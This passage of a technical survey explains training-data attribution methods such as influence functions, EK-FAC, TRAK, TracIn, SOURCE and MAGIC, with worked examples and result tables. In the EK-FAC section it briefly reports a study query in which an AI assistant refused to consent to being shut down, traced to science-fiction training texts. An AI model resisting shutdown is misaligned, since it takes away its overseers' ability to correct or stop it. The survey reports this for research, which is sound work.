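Rescaled influence functions still underestimate the effect of removing duplicates. When the regression data contain (3, 6) twice, removing both copies lowers the prediction by 1.57. Adding up the two influence functions gives 0.34, and adding up the rescaled ones gives 0.56. A Newton step that removes both points together gives exactly 1.57, but it needs a new Hessian for every group. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the sum of rescaled influence functions stays close to the Newton step when different examples push the parameters in nearly unrelated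 directions, but duplicates push them in the same direction.

### A Hessian too large to write down

For a neural network, the inverse Hessian is the hard part of the formula to compute. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which would take four terabytes to store. Inverting it directly would take on the order of $10^{18}$ operations.

The Hessian of a network may also have no useful inverse. Training usually stops before reaching a minimum, so the loss may curve downwards in some directions, and in others it is almost flat. Most methods therefore replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ is the Hessian computed as if the network's outputs were linear in its parameters, and it never has negative curvature. The damping term $\lambda$ adds a small positive curvature in every direction. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a direction with curvature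 100 is almost unaffected, but the inverse for a direction with curvature 0.01 drops from 100 to about 9. Damping prevents huge estimates but introduces the assumption that the parameters stay close to their current values.

Estimating the effect requires only the product of the inverse and the query gradient, not the whole inverse. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, explain that one can compute this product once per query and then take its dot product with each training example's gradient. Leave-one-out retraining requires a separate training run for each example left out.

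**Iterative solvers.** Koh and Liang computed the product with LiSSA, an algorithm that generalises the series $1/a = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \dots$ from numbers to matrices. Each step multiplies the current estimate by the Hessian of a small batch of examples without constructing the full matrix, and takes at least as much compute as a gradient.

The series converges slowly in flat directions. Ten terms give 99.9% of the answer where the curvature is 0.5, but a thousand terms give only 63% where it is 0.001. Networks have both kinds of direction, so a single query may need thousands of terms. Stopping after $J$ terms with step size $\alpha$ has roughly the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping.

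The flat directions affect how accurate the estimate is. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) computed influence functions for small networks trained on images of digits and clothing. When they kept only the directions with high curvature, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well a method predicts the behavior of retrained models, fell considerably.

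**EK-FAC.** A different approach is to approximate the Hessian by something easy to invert. K-FAC, which James Martens and Roger Grosse published in 2015 to speed up training, makes two simplifications. It treats each layer of the network separately, and it assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. The Gauss-Newton matrix of a layer is then a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices:

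$$G_\text{layer} \approx A \otimes S,$$

where $A$ holds the average products of pairs of inputs and $S$ those of pairs of output gradients. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its matrix has a trillion entries, but $A$ and $S$ have only a million each. Inverting these two is enough.

EK-FAC, a 2018 refinement, keeps K-FAC's directions but remeasures the curvature along each one from the data. This adds one number per weight. Damping also becomes easy, since it only requires adding $\lambda$ to each of these numbers.

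With EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues computed influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion parameters, whereas the largest earlier attempt had used 300 million. They also processed dozens of queries together, so they computed each training gradient only once per batch of queries. In one query, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query. For the largest model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene about a lonely ship's computer, followed by a story about a man close to death in a desert.

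These examples are suggestive, but they don't test what retraining would do. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC on smaller models against a modified training problem that keeps the parameters near their trained values. In that check, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and far faster. They covered only some of each model's layers and searched only a fraction of the training text, so they probably missed some passages more influential than the ones they found.

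*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) compares EK-FAC with the Arnoldi method, which keeps only the Hessian's dominant directions. On a small language model, Arnoldi gave poor estimates and took about 120 times as much compute per pair of texts as EK-FAC. The estimates may well have been poor partly because Arnoldi discards the flat directions.

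**ASTRA.** EK-FAC is fast, but extra compute cannot remove the error from its simplifications. LiSSA has no such error but converges slowly. Wang and colleagues combine the two in a method called ASTRA. It starts from the EK-FAC answer $x$ and repeatedly corrects it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha \, P^{-1} \big( \nabla f - (G + \lambda I)\, x \big).$$

The term in brackets is the remaining error, measured on a batch of examples, and $P$ is the damped EK-FAC matrix. Suppose the curvature in some direction is 0.001 and EK-FAC estimates it as 0.002. With $\alpha = 1$ and no noise, each step halves the error, so ten steps reduce it as much as thousands of LiSSA steps would. In practice the batches are noisy and ASTRA takes smaller steps, but it usually converged within 200 steps.

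ASTRA improved accuracy substantially, reaching an LDS of about 0.5 in many of the tests with one trained model. On CIFAR-10 photographs with a ResNet-9, a convolutional network, influence functions scored 0.25 with EK-FAC and 0.6 with ASTRA averaged over several models. EK-FAC needs extra simplifications for convolution layers, which probably explains the large improvement there. Some of the poor reputation of influence functions therefore seems to come from badly inverted Hessians rather than the formula itself.

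### How TRAK works

TRAK avoids the large Hessian by turning the network into a small logistic regression. Park and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Linearise the model. Near the trained parameters, approximate the network's output by a straight-line function of the parameters. The output here is $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. The loss is then exactly that of a logistic regression whose inputs are the network's gradients.
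2. Project the gradients. Multiply each gradient, which may have millions of entries, by a random matrix to get a list of $k$ numbers. A theorem by William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss guarantees that this roughly preserves dot products, which are all that the regression depends on. For CIFAR-10, $k$ was 20,000.
3. Apply the one-step Newton formula to this smaller regression.
4. Repeat with several networks, each trained on a different random subset of the data, and average.
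5. Shrink all scores towards zero and set the smallest ones to exactly zero. This helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but not on the tasks with two classes.

In step 3, the version that Park and colleagues actually use is simpler than the Newton formula. Let $\phi_i$ be the projected gradient of example $z_i$, $\Phi$ the table of all of them, and $\phi$ the query's projected gradient. With one network, the score is

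$$\phi^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi_i \, (1 - p_i).$$

The last factor gives more weight to examples that the network has not fitted well. The formula no longer includes the leverage correction, so it is an influence function with a Gauss-Newton matrix.

Park and colleagues dropped the correction because it made no difference to the LDS, which was 0.499 with or without it on a cats-and-dogs subset of CIFAR-10. The LDS depends only on how a method ranks subsets, so a correction that is similar for all examples can't change it much, even if the scores are too small without it. But removing the matrix $(\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1}$ reduced the LDS to 0.056, so similarity between gradients is a poor guide to an example's effect without the curvature.

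### The 2023 comparison

Park and colleagues compared TRAK with datamodels, influence functions computed with LiSSA, and TracIn, which adds up dot products of gradients over checkpoints. The times are for a single A100 graphics processor:

| Dataset | Method | Trained models | Minutes | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRAK | 20 | 20 | 0.271 |
| | Datamodels | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
| | TracIn | 20 | 60 | 0.056 |
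| | Influence function | 1 | 20,000 | 0.037 |
| Matching questions to answers | TRAK | 10 | 640 | 0.416 |
| | Datamodels | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.344 |
| | TracIn | 1 | 284 | 0.077 |
| | Influence function | 1 | 18,000 | 0.114 |
| ImageNet | TRAK | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 |
| | Datamodels | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.145 |
| | TracIn | 1 | 76 | 0.008 |
| | Influence function | 20 | over 100,000 | 0.037 |

TRAK was more accurate than these datamodels and between 125 and 275 times faster. Datamodels can become more accurate than TRAK, but only with even more training runs.

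The influence functions could have done better in this comparison. Park and colleagues used gradients from the last layer only, because the solver diverged or ran out of memory with more layers. The same restriction lowers TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-10 from 0.413 to 0.120, with 100 models in both cases. The 20,000 minutes are also an extrapolation to the whole test set. If that means all 10,000 test photographs, a single query takes about two minutes. The comparison is a fair record of what people could run in 2023, but the later results with ASTRA show that it is weak evidence about the influence function itself.

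A better argument for TRAK comes from an experiment in which Park and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on encyclopedia abstracts and searched for the ones that had taught it particular facts. TRAK was much worse than an ordinary keyword search at finding abstracts that stated the fact. They then removed the abstracts each method had picked for 50 facts and fine-tuned the model again. Accuracy on those facts fell by 34% when they removed TRAK's choices, by 10% when they removed the keyword search's choices, and by only 12% when they removed all the abstracts labelled as stating the facts. So the texts that cause a model to know a fact often don't state it, and only retraining could show that TRAK had found the more important ones.

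### Retraining returns through the average

TRAK's accuracy depends heavily on step 4. On the cats-and-dogs task, its LDS was about 0.1 with one model and about 0.5 with 100. Each model trains on a random half of the data, so training 100 models takes 50 run-equivalents. Although TRAK is a gradient-based method, using 100 models requires much of the retraining that gradients were supposed to avoid.

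TRAK still uses its training runs far more efficiently than a datamodel does. A datamodel gets one number per query from each network, while TRAK also gets a gradient for every training example. Twenty networks are far too few to fit a datamodel's 50,000 coefficients, but they are enough for TRAK to compute a useful average.

Averaging helps partly because errors specific to one network cancel out. The random subsets also help with duplicates. Wang and colleagues found that averaging often raised ASTRA's LDS from about 0.5 to 0.6, and that it helped more when the inverse Hessian was accurate. Their explanation is that a method can be limited by a poor inverse or by its assumptions about training, and averaging mostly helps with the second problem.

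Using several checkpoints from each training run can reduce the number of runs needed. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues got an LDS of 0.329 with 100 checkpoints from only five runs, compared with 0.355 from 100 separate runs. But accuracy is lower when only one model can be trained, as is usual with large language models.

### Where TRAK's errors come from

In February 2026, Tong and colleagues published a theory of the errors in TRAK's first three steps. They found that the leave-one-out formula is accurate but that linearisation can cause an error as large as the effect being estimated, which implies that TRAK's exact ranking of examples is unreliable. The theory also explains why TRAK works despite these errors.

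They compare two extreme cases. In the first, the query is a training example, so that example should have a large effect on it. In the second, the query is independent of the training data. If the true parameter vector has length $B$, the effect is of order $B^2/n$ in the first case and at most about $B/n$ in the second. $B$ is large in a large model, so the two cases can still be told apart despite the linearisation error.

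Random projection can close the gap between related and unrelated scores. Reducing $d$ parameters to $k$ numbers multiplies related scores by about $k/d$, but unrelated scores by only about $\sqrt{k/d}$. For example, keeping a quarter of the dimensions cuts related scores to a quarter and unrelated scores to a half. For related scores to remain distinguishable from unrelated ones, $k$ must be much larger than $d/B^2$.

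They illustrated this with a simulated 200-parameter classifier. For each stage, they divided the 5th percentile of the related scores by the 95th percentile of the unrelated scores. A ratio above 1 means the two groups hardly overlap.

| Stage | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Actual retraining | 1.66 |
| After linearisation | 1.49 |
| With the leave-one-out formula | 1.49 |
| Projected to 150 dimensions | 1.42 |
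| Projected to 100 | 1.11 |
| Projected to 50 | 0.89 |
| Projected to 20 | 0.42 |

TRAK should therefore be good at finding the few examples that matter most but bad at ranking the rest. That is enough for debugging, but not for deciding how much to pay each data owner.

The theory's implications for choosing $k$ in practice are less clear. The main proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, but most neural networks have more. Park and colleagues also found that raising $k$ beyond a certain point lowered the LDS. One likely reason is that TRAK has no damping, so its matrix becomes hard to invert as $k$ approaches the number of examples. Still, Tong and colleagues saw similar behaviour on CIFAR-10, where small projections again weakened the ranking.

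### Storing the gradients

Explaining many predictions of a large model requires either recomputing the training gradients for each batch of queries or storing them. EK-FAC usually recomputes them. LoGRA, a 2024 method, stores them after a random projection, as TRAK does, but it projects each layer's gradient matrix from both sides, which requires much smaller random matrices. Projecting to more dimensions makes the scores more accurate, but the files of stored gradients quickly become very large.

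Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, compress these files. A layer's projected gradient is a table of numbers, and LoRIF approximates it by the product of one column and one row. A table of 192 by 768 has 147,456 entries, but the column and the row together have only 960. (LoRIF can also add up several such products for more accuracy.)

The curvature matrix for such a layer would still have 147,456 rows and columns and take up more than 80 gigabytes. LoRIF keeps the curvature of only the few thousand strongest directions and treats the others as having no curvature except the damping. The flat directions matter a lot, so retaining them may be why the approximation does so little harm.

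Li and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model, with about 233,000 training texts and 487 queries:

| Method | LDS | Gradient storage (GiB) | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2 (curvature only) | 20 hours |
| LoGRA, large | 0.312 | 575 | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, large | 0.343 | 511 | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA, medium | 0.214 | 144 | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, medium | 0.207 | 17 | 26 seconds |

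Compression noticeably lowers the score. With the same projection and curvature approximation as the medium version of LoRIF, uncompressed gradients scored 0.353 but took up 2,298 GiB. LoRIF does better for the same amount of storage because a rough approximation of a large projection is better than an exact copy of a small one.

Li and colleagues also applied LoRIF to the 70-billion-parameter model Apertus and 3.8 million of its fine-tuning examples. Retraining on subsets was infeasible, so they trained the model for one more step on the highest-scoring examples and measured how much more probable its original answer became. By this measure, LoRIF did about twice as well as LoGRA with less storage. This test is much weaker than retraining, because it measures the effect of training on the examples again rather than the effect of leaving them out. Preparing the stored gradients and curvature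 took about 200 hours on two H200 graphics processors, so the method makes sense only for someone with many predictions to explain.

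## Estimating the effect by following the training run

An influence function starts from the finished model, so it doesn't account for when the model trained on an example or what it trained on afterwards. Other gradient-based methods also use the training run. They range from TracIn, which needs a few checkpoints, to MAGIC, which goes back through every step and can predict the results of retraining almost perfectly, at least for short runs.

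### Why the final model is not enough

Suppose a model is a single number, $\theta$, which starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards the label of one example. Training on the label 4 and then on the label 1 moves $\theta$ from 0 to 2 and then to 1.5. In the opposite order it goes to 0.5 and then to 2.25. Without the 4, $\theta$ ends at 0.5 in either case, so removing the 4 lowers the result by 1.0 if it came first and by 1.75 if it came last.

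The order of training examples matters for large language models because they often go through their training text only once. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, point out that an influence function gives two copies of a text the same score even if they occurred at different points in the run. They trained a language model with 410 million parameters on 1% of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and estimated how much each batch influenced the final model. The estimated influence was high for a very short time at the start, then low for much longer, and it rose again late in training.

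They also tested whether this timing matters in practice by choosing training batches for their similarity to held-out text during only part of the run. Doing this only in the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of doing it throughout. Doing it only in the early and late phases, which together make up less than half of the run, gave about the same benefit as doing it throughout.

Another problem is that once a network has fitted an example well, the gradient of that example's loss is close to zero, even if the example greatly changed the network earlier in training.

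### TracIn

In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) start from the case where each training step uses a single example. They credit that example with the change in the query's loss during the step. The credits of all the examples then add up exactly to the total change in the loss over training.

This requires measuring the query's loss at every step, which means choosing the query before training. It also gives no way to divide the credit for a step among the examples in a batch. TracIn solves the second problem with gradients. For a small step, the change in the query's loss is roughly the dot product of the step and the query's gradient. The step is a sum of the examples' gradients, so the change splits into one term per example. On a small network for handwritten digits, this approximation had a correlation of 0.978 with the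 actual change in loss at each step.

To avoid following every step, the practical version uses $k$ saved checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z_i) = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \eta_c \, \nabla \ell_i(\theta_c) \cdot \nabla f(\theta_c).$$

Here $\theta_c$ are the parameters at checkpoint $c$, $\ell_i$ is the loss on the training example, and $f$ is the loss on the query. The learning rate $\eta_c$ sets the size of the training steps around that checkpoint. The formula assumes that the model trains on each example exactly once between checkpoints.

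Take a model with two parameters and two checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Learning rate | Example's gradient | Query's gradient | Dot product | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | (2, −1) | (3, 1) | 5 | +0.50 |
| Final | 0.02 | (0.5, 1) | (1, −2) | −1.5 | −0.03 |

The score is 0.47, so training on the example lowered the query's loss by roughly that amount. Using only the final checkpoint would give −0.03, which would suggest that the example slightly raised the loss.

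The choice of checkpoints affects the result. Garima and colleagues recommend taking them from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because the loss fluctuates at the start of training and the gradients are tiny after convergence. When they used TracIn to look for wrong labels in CIFAR-10, the 30th checkpoint highlighted mislabelled deer and frogs more, while the 150th highlighted mislabelled trucks more, probably because the network had learned these classes at different times.

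TracIn was good at finding wrong labels. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels to the most plausible wrong class, trained a network, and ranked the training images by each image's influence on its own loss. The top 20% of the ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and for the representer method of Yeh and colleagues. All three methods used only the network's last layer. But predicting the effect of retraining is a much harder test, and TracIn had a very low linear datamodeling score (LDS) on it in the comparison by Park and colleagues.

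### What later steps do to an early change

TracIn's credit for a training step leaves out what happens after that step. The one-number model from earlier trains on the label 4 and then on the label 1, with a learning rate of 0.5. The query has the label 3, and its loss is half the squared error. Initially, the gradient of the loss is −4 for the label 4 and −3 for the query, so the first-order credit for the first step is $0.5 \times (-4) \times (-3) = 6$. The query's loss actually falls by 4.0 in that step, from 4.5 to 0.5.

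The next step moves $\theta$ halfway towards 1, which halves the difference that the 4 made. With both examples, $\theta$ ends at 1.5 and the query's loss is 1.125. Without the 4, $\theta$ ends at 0.5 and the loss is 3.125. The leave-one-out effect is therefore 2.0, a third of the first-order credit. In a real network, later steps can also amplify an early change.

Garima and colleagues might not count this as an error. They want to explain how the loss fell during one run, and they consider the effect of removing an example a worse measure when the data contain near-copies. That is a reasonable way to assign credit, but a developer who wants to know what deleting an example would do needs a different measure. The checkpoint version also ignores the order of examples within the run, so it gives identical examples identical scores, as Hammoudeh and Lowd note.

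### Data Shapley in one training run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) derives almost the same formula from the Shapley value. It treats each training step as a separate game among the examples in the batch. The value of a group of examples is the change in the query's loss that the step would have caused if it had used only that group. Each example's in-run Shapley value is the sum of its Shapley values over all the steps.

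If we approximate the loss by its slope, the examples in a batch don't interact. An example's value for a step is then the learning rate times the dot product of its gradient and the query's gradient. This is TracIn calculated at every step instead of at checkpoints. A second-order version also accounts for overlap between examples in the same batch. On GPT-2, the first-order version usually estimated the change in loss to within 10%, and the second-order version to within 4%.

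In-run Shapley values are not a cheap estimate of ordinary Data Shapley, which compares models trained from scratch on different subsets. Here, every group of examples starts each step from the parameters that the full dataset produced. The one-number model is small enough to compute both kinds of value exactly, using the fall in the query's loss as the payoff:

| Example | In-run Shapley value | Shapley value from retraining | Loss increase if removed |
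|---|---|---|---|
| Label 4 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Label 1 | −0.625 | 0.375 | −0.625 |

Both kinds of Shapley value add up to 3.375, the total fall in the loss, but the 1 has a positive value only with retraining. In the actual run, it pulled $\theta$ away from the query's label. With retraining, it also gets credit for the case where it is the only example and moves $\theta$ from 0 to 0.5.

The main attraction of the in-run version is its speed. Wang, Mittal and colleagues compute the dot products as part of the ordinary training calculations, which adds almost no running time, provided the query is available during training. When they applied it to GPT-2 training on the Pile, about 16% of the training text was scored as harmful. With that text removed, the model learned faster and performed better. The scores are therefore useful for cleaning data, but this test doesn't show that they correctly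 predict the effect of each text.

The method assumes plain gradient descent, in which each step is proportional to the gradient. Most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale the step for each parameter using running averages of past gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) points out that the original formula does not extend directly to Adam.

### Unrolled differentiation

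Unrolled differentiation follows an early change through every later step. Let step $t$ be $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla L_t(\theta_t)$, where $L_t$ is the loss on that step's batch and $H_t$ is its Hessian. If $\theta_t$ shifts by a small amount $\delta$, the gradient shifts by about $H_t \delta$, so after the step the shift is

$$(I - \eta_t H_t)\,\delta.$$

Each later step multiplies the shift by another such factor. Leaving example $z_i$ out of step $s$ starts with a shift of $\eta_s \nabla \ell_i(\theta_s)$, if we absorb the batch size into the learning rate. With $T$ steps in total, the estimated effect on the query is

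$$\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\right] \eta_s \nabla \ell_i(\theta_s).$$

If the model trains on the example several times, we add up one such term for each time.

With a learning rate of 0.1, a shift in a direction with curvature 5 halves at every step, and only 0.1% of it remains after ten steps. In a direction with curvature 0.01, 99% remains after ten steps. If the curvature is −0.5, the shift grows by 5% per step and is about 130 times as large after 100 steps.

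For the label 4 in the one-number model, the formula gives $-1.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times (-4) = 1.5$, which is much closer to the true effect of 2.0 than the credit of 6 is. The formula gets the change in $\theta$ exactly right, so the error comes from treating the query's loss as linear in $\theta$.

Satoshi Hara and colleagues used this method for neural networks in 2019. It requires saving the parameters from every step, which takes far too much storage for a large model. As of 2024, the largest network anyone had applied it to exactly seems to have had about 300,000 parameters.

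Wang, Song and colleagues made it more practical by approximating the Hessians with products of gradients and compressing the gradients. They work backwards from the end of the run and compute one vector for each training example. The example's score is the dot product of this vector and the query's gradient, so new queries need very little extra computation. In their formula, the score also depends on the order of the training examples. For example, an early text about quantum computing has less influence if many similar texts follow it, because those texts teach the model the same things.

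The formula has to match the way the model was trained. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* compares the usual version, which assumes plain gradient descent, with one for AdamW. The test was to leave an example out of one step, finish the run, and measure the change in loss. For GPT-2, at the lowest learning rate tested, switching to the AdamW version raised the rank correlation with the actual changes from 0.48 to 0.84. The learning rate sometimes mattered more. On a small network for handwritten digits, the AdamW version's correlation fell from 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 to 0.21 at 0.001. The error also grew with the number of steps left in the run, since every step adds a little more.

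### SOURCE

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, a method that avoids storing every step by dividing the run into a few segments. Within each segment, SOURCE replaces the changing gradients, Hessians and learning rates with their averages, which it estimates from saved checkpoints. Most of the paper's experiments with full training runs used six checkpoints and three segments.

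With constant averages, the long product has a simple form. Consider a segment of $K$ steps with average learning rate $\eta$, and a direction with curvature $\sigma$. The share of an earlier change that survives the segment is about $e^{-\eta K \sigma}$. An example's gradient during the segment moves the parameters in proportion to

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose $\eta K = 100$. For a curvature of 1, this expression is almost exactly $1/\sigma = 1$, as in an influence function. For a curvature of 0.001, it is 95, whereas the inverse Hessian would give 1,000. Training ends before the parameters can move as far in this low-curvature direction as the inverse Hessian implies.

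This also gives a reason for damping. An influence function with a damping term of $1/(\eta K)$, here 0.01, gives 91 in the flat direction, close to the 95 from SOURCE. Bae and colleagues conclude that a damped influence function is roughly SOURCE with a single segment. SOURCE improves most on a damped influence function when the gradients and curvature change a lot during training, or when training has separate stages.

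Experiments compared SOURCE with TracIn, TRAK, EK-FAC influence functions and a similarity measure by retraining on 100 random halves of each dataset, with at least five seeds per half. SOURCE had the highest linear datamodeling score (LDS) on every task when each method used one training run for attribution, and on every task except CIFAR-10 when each method was averaged over ten runs.

SOURCE's advantage was largest for networks that had trained for only three passes over partly corrupted data, and for networks trained on one dataset and then another. In the second case, an influence function has to pool the two datasets, while SOURCE can estimate how much of the first dataset's effect remained after training on the second. In these difficult cases, SOURCE with one run usually did better than the other methods with ten.

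### MAGIC

A metagradient is the derivative of a model's output with respect to a choice made before training, such as the weight of each training example. MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, calculates this derivative exactly through the whole training run, without averaging or an approximate Hessian. The calculation includes the running averages kept by an optimiser such as Adam.

The calculation uses an algorithm called REPLAY, from Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*:

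1. Train the model and save its state at some of the steps.
2. Compute the query's gradient at the final state.
3. Go back one step. Work out how the weight of each example in that batch affected the query through this step, and how the query depends on the state before the step.
4. Repeat until the start of training, and add up the contributions of each example.

One backward pass through the training run scores every training example for one query. In the one-number model, the query's gradient at the end of training is −1.5, and passing back through the second step halves it to −0.75. The training example 4 had raised $\theta$ by 2, so the estimated effect of removing it is $-0.75 \times (-2) = 1.5$, as before. The derivative is exact, but the effect of removing an example is still a linear estimate.

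The backward pass uses the states in reverse order. Saving all of them takes too much storage, so REPLAY saves a few and repeats parts of the training to recover the others. For a run of 1,000 steps, it could save every 100th state, rerun the last 100 steps while saving every tenth state, and then rerun the last ten steps while saving every state. This method stores about 30 states at a time and takes about four times as many training steps as the original run. The reruns have to reproduce the original run exactly, so MAGIC estimates the fixed-seed effect.

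Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random parts of the training set and retraining with the same seed. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned on instructions. TRAK and EK-FAC scored at most about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also correctly predicted the size of the changes in loss, while the other methods' predictions were not of the right order of magnitude.

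These results are impressive, but the test favours MAGIC. Ilyas and Engstrom say that the other methods estimate the average effect over seeds, not the effect for a fixed seed. The test also removes only 1% of the data, and a straight-line estimate works best for such small changes to the full dataset. An LDS from this test is therefore not comparable with one measured by training on random halves of the data with several seeds.

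The predictions become less accurate as more data are removed, and Ilyas and Engstrom report a clear decline by the time 20% is removed. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) later reported an LDS on CIFAR-10 of 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, the LDS was above 0.99 in both cases. The decline evidently depends on the training run and may be slower when a model starts from pretrained parameters.

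### Training has to be smooth

A derivative is useful only if a small change in an example's weight has a predictable effect. Suppose that raising the weight by 0.1 raises the query's loss by 0.020, and raising the weight by another 0.1 raises the loss by another 0.021. A straight line then describes the effect well. If the second increase lowers the loss by 0.3 instead, the derivative at the starting point is almost useless for predicting the effect of larger changes.

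Engstrom and colleagues call a training procedure metasmooth if the slope changes only slowly as the weights change. They measure this by training with three slightly different sets of weights and checking how much the slope changes. Ordinary training often isn't metasmooth, and when they applied REPLAY to it, the derivatives were often infinite or unhelpful. One can usually make the procedure smoother, but finding the right modification may take a lot of work.

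Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training normally for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point. The scores then leave out the effect of the data in those steps. That could be a serious omission, because Wang, Song and colleagues found that data had a lot of influence at the very start of training.

### Many queries at once

MAGIC also needs a separate backward pass for every query, and each pass takes several times as much compute as training the model. For 500 queries, that is far more compute than most people have. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues published a way to reduce the number of passes.

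Because derivatives are linear, a backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of queries' gradients returns the same weighted sum of their scores for every training example. Chen and colleagues measure a limited number of these sums and estimate each query's list of scores as the closest mixture of the measured lists. Finding that mixture also requires the derivative in the forward direction, so each backward pass comes with one forward pass.

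They choose the combinations in two ways. MAGE tries to minimise the total error in the scores, which favours queries with large scores. SPELL gives the queries more equal weight and aims for a high average LDS. For 500 queries and 1% of the data removed, the average LDS was:

| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10 | Children's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | 50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
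| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Random combinations | 100 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL gets about half of MAGIC's score with a fifth of the passes. This is better than the alternatives in the table but gives up most of what made MAGIC attractive. Chen and colleagues also don't compare SPELL with TRAK or EK-FAC, which can handle many queries with little extra work, so it is unclear whether 100 backward passes are a good use of compute.

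With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, MAGE's scores had a relative error of only 0.16, but its LDS was 0.34. A few queries with very large scores dominate the total error, so a method can estimate those accurately and still do badly on most of the others.

### Long training runs

Most of the evidence for MAGIC comes from short runs or fine-tuning. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, November 2026) tested it on language models trained from scratch on half web text and half artificial arithmetic. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, while problems that add and then multiply were kept only for testing. The larger model, with 152 million parameters, solved all 200 test problems.

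The first attempt at attribution covered the whole 30,518-step training run of a model with 86 million parameters. The derivative grew by about 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards through the run. At 0.45% per step, this compounds to a factor of about $10^{59}$, but the largest number that ordinary single-precision arithmetic can represent is about $10^{38}$. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined.

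Lee and colleagues then limited the size of the derivative during the backward pass. The scores were finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Each figure comes from 12 retrained subsets, too few to distinguish a weak correlation from none, but both are clearly far below the 0.96 and 0.97 from the earlier experiments. Increasing the damping in the optimiser, which might have made training smoother, stopped the model from learning arithmetic.

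Short windows worked much better. Lee and colleagues took a saved checkpoint, trained for another 100 steps on new text, and attributed only those steps. To check the scores, they removed 1% of the new text in 48 different ways and retrained from the same checkpoint. For the larger model, the results were:

| Test problems solved at the start of the window | Median LDS |
|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.99 |
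| 17 of 200 | 0.86 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.99 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.99 |

On six windows from the two models, they also tried the dot product of the gradients at the starting checkpoint, which is TracIn with one checkpoint. Its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.21, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC. Following the later steps therefore improves the estimates a lot, even over a short period. SOURCE exceeded their 24-hour limit, so it remains untested on these models.

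The windows can't be much longer than this. For the smaller model, with 256 blocks of text per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400 steps. It was also close to zero with 64 blocks per step, but those windows contained more steps, so the experiments don't separate the effect of batch size from the effect of window length.

Even accurate scores applied to only one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks correlated with the old one at 0.09 at most. Patterns across types of data were more stable. Worked arithmetic examples and isolated arithmetic facts were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks.

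To see what each type of data contributed overall, they removed one type at a time and trained for eight passes over the rest. The model trained without the worked examples solved none of the test problems, and the one trained without the isolated facts solved 126, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. Removing arithmetic in the form of computer code or ordinary sentences made less difference. The four types of arithmetic data ranked in the same order here as in the window scores, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The worked examples also had the same format as the test problems, so removing them may have hurt partly because the model never learned how to write out its answers.

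## Why gradient scores and retraining can disagree

A gradient-based score can differ from the result of retraining because it is a poor estimate of the effect that retraining measures, or because it is a good estimate of a different effect. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, published in September 2026, Li and colleagues call the first problem "approximation error" and the second "specification mismatch". A better formula can reduce approximation error but not specification mismatch.

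### What a score measures

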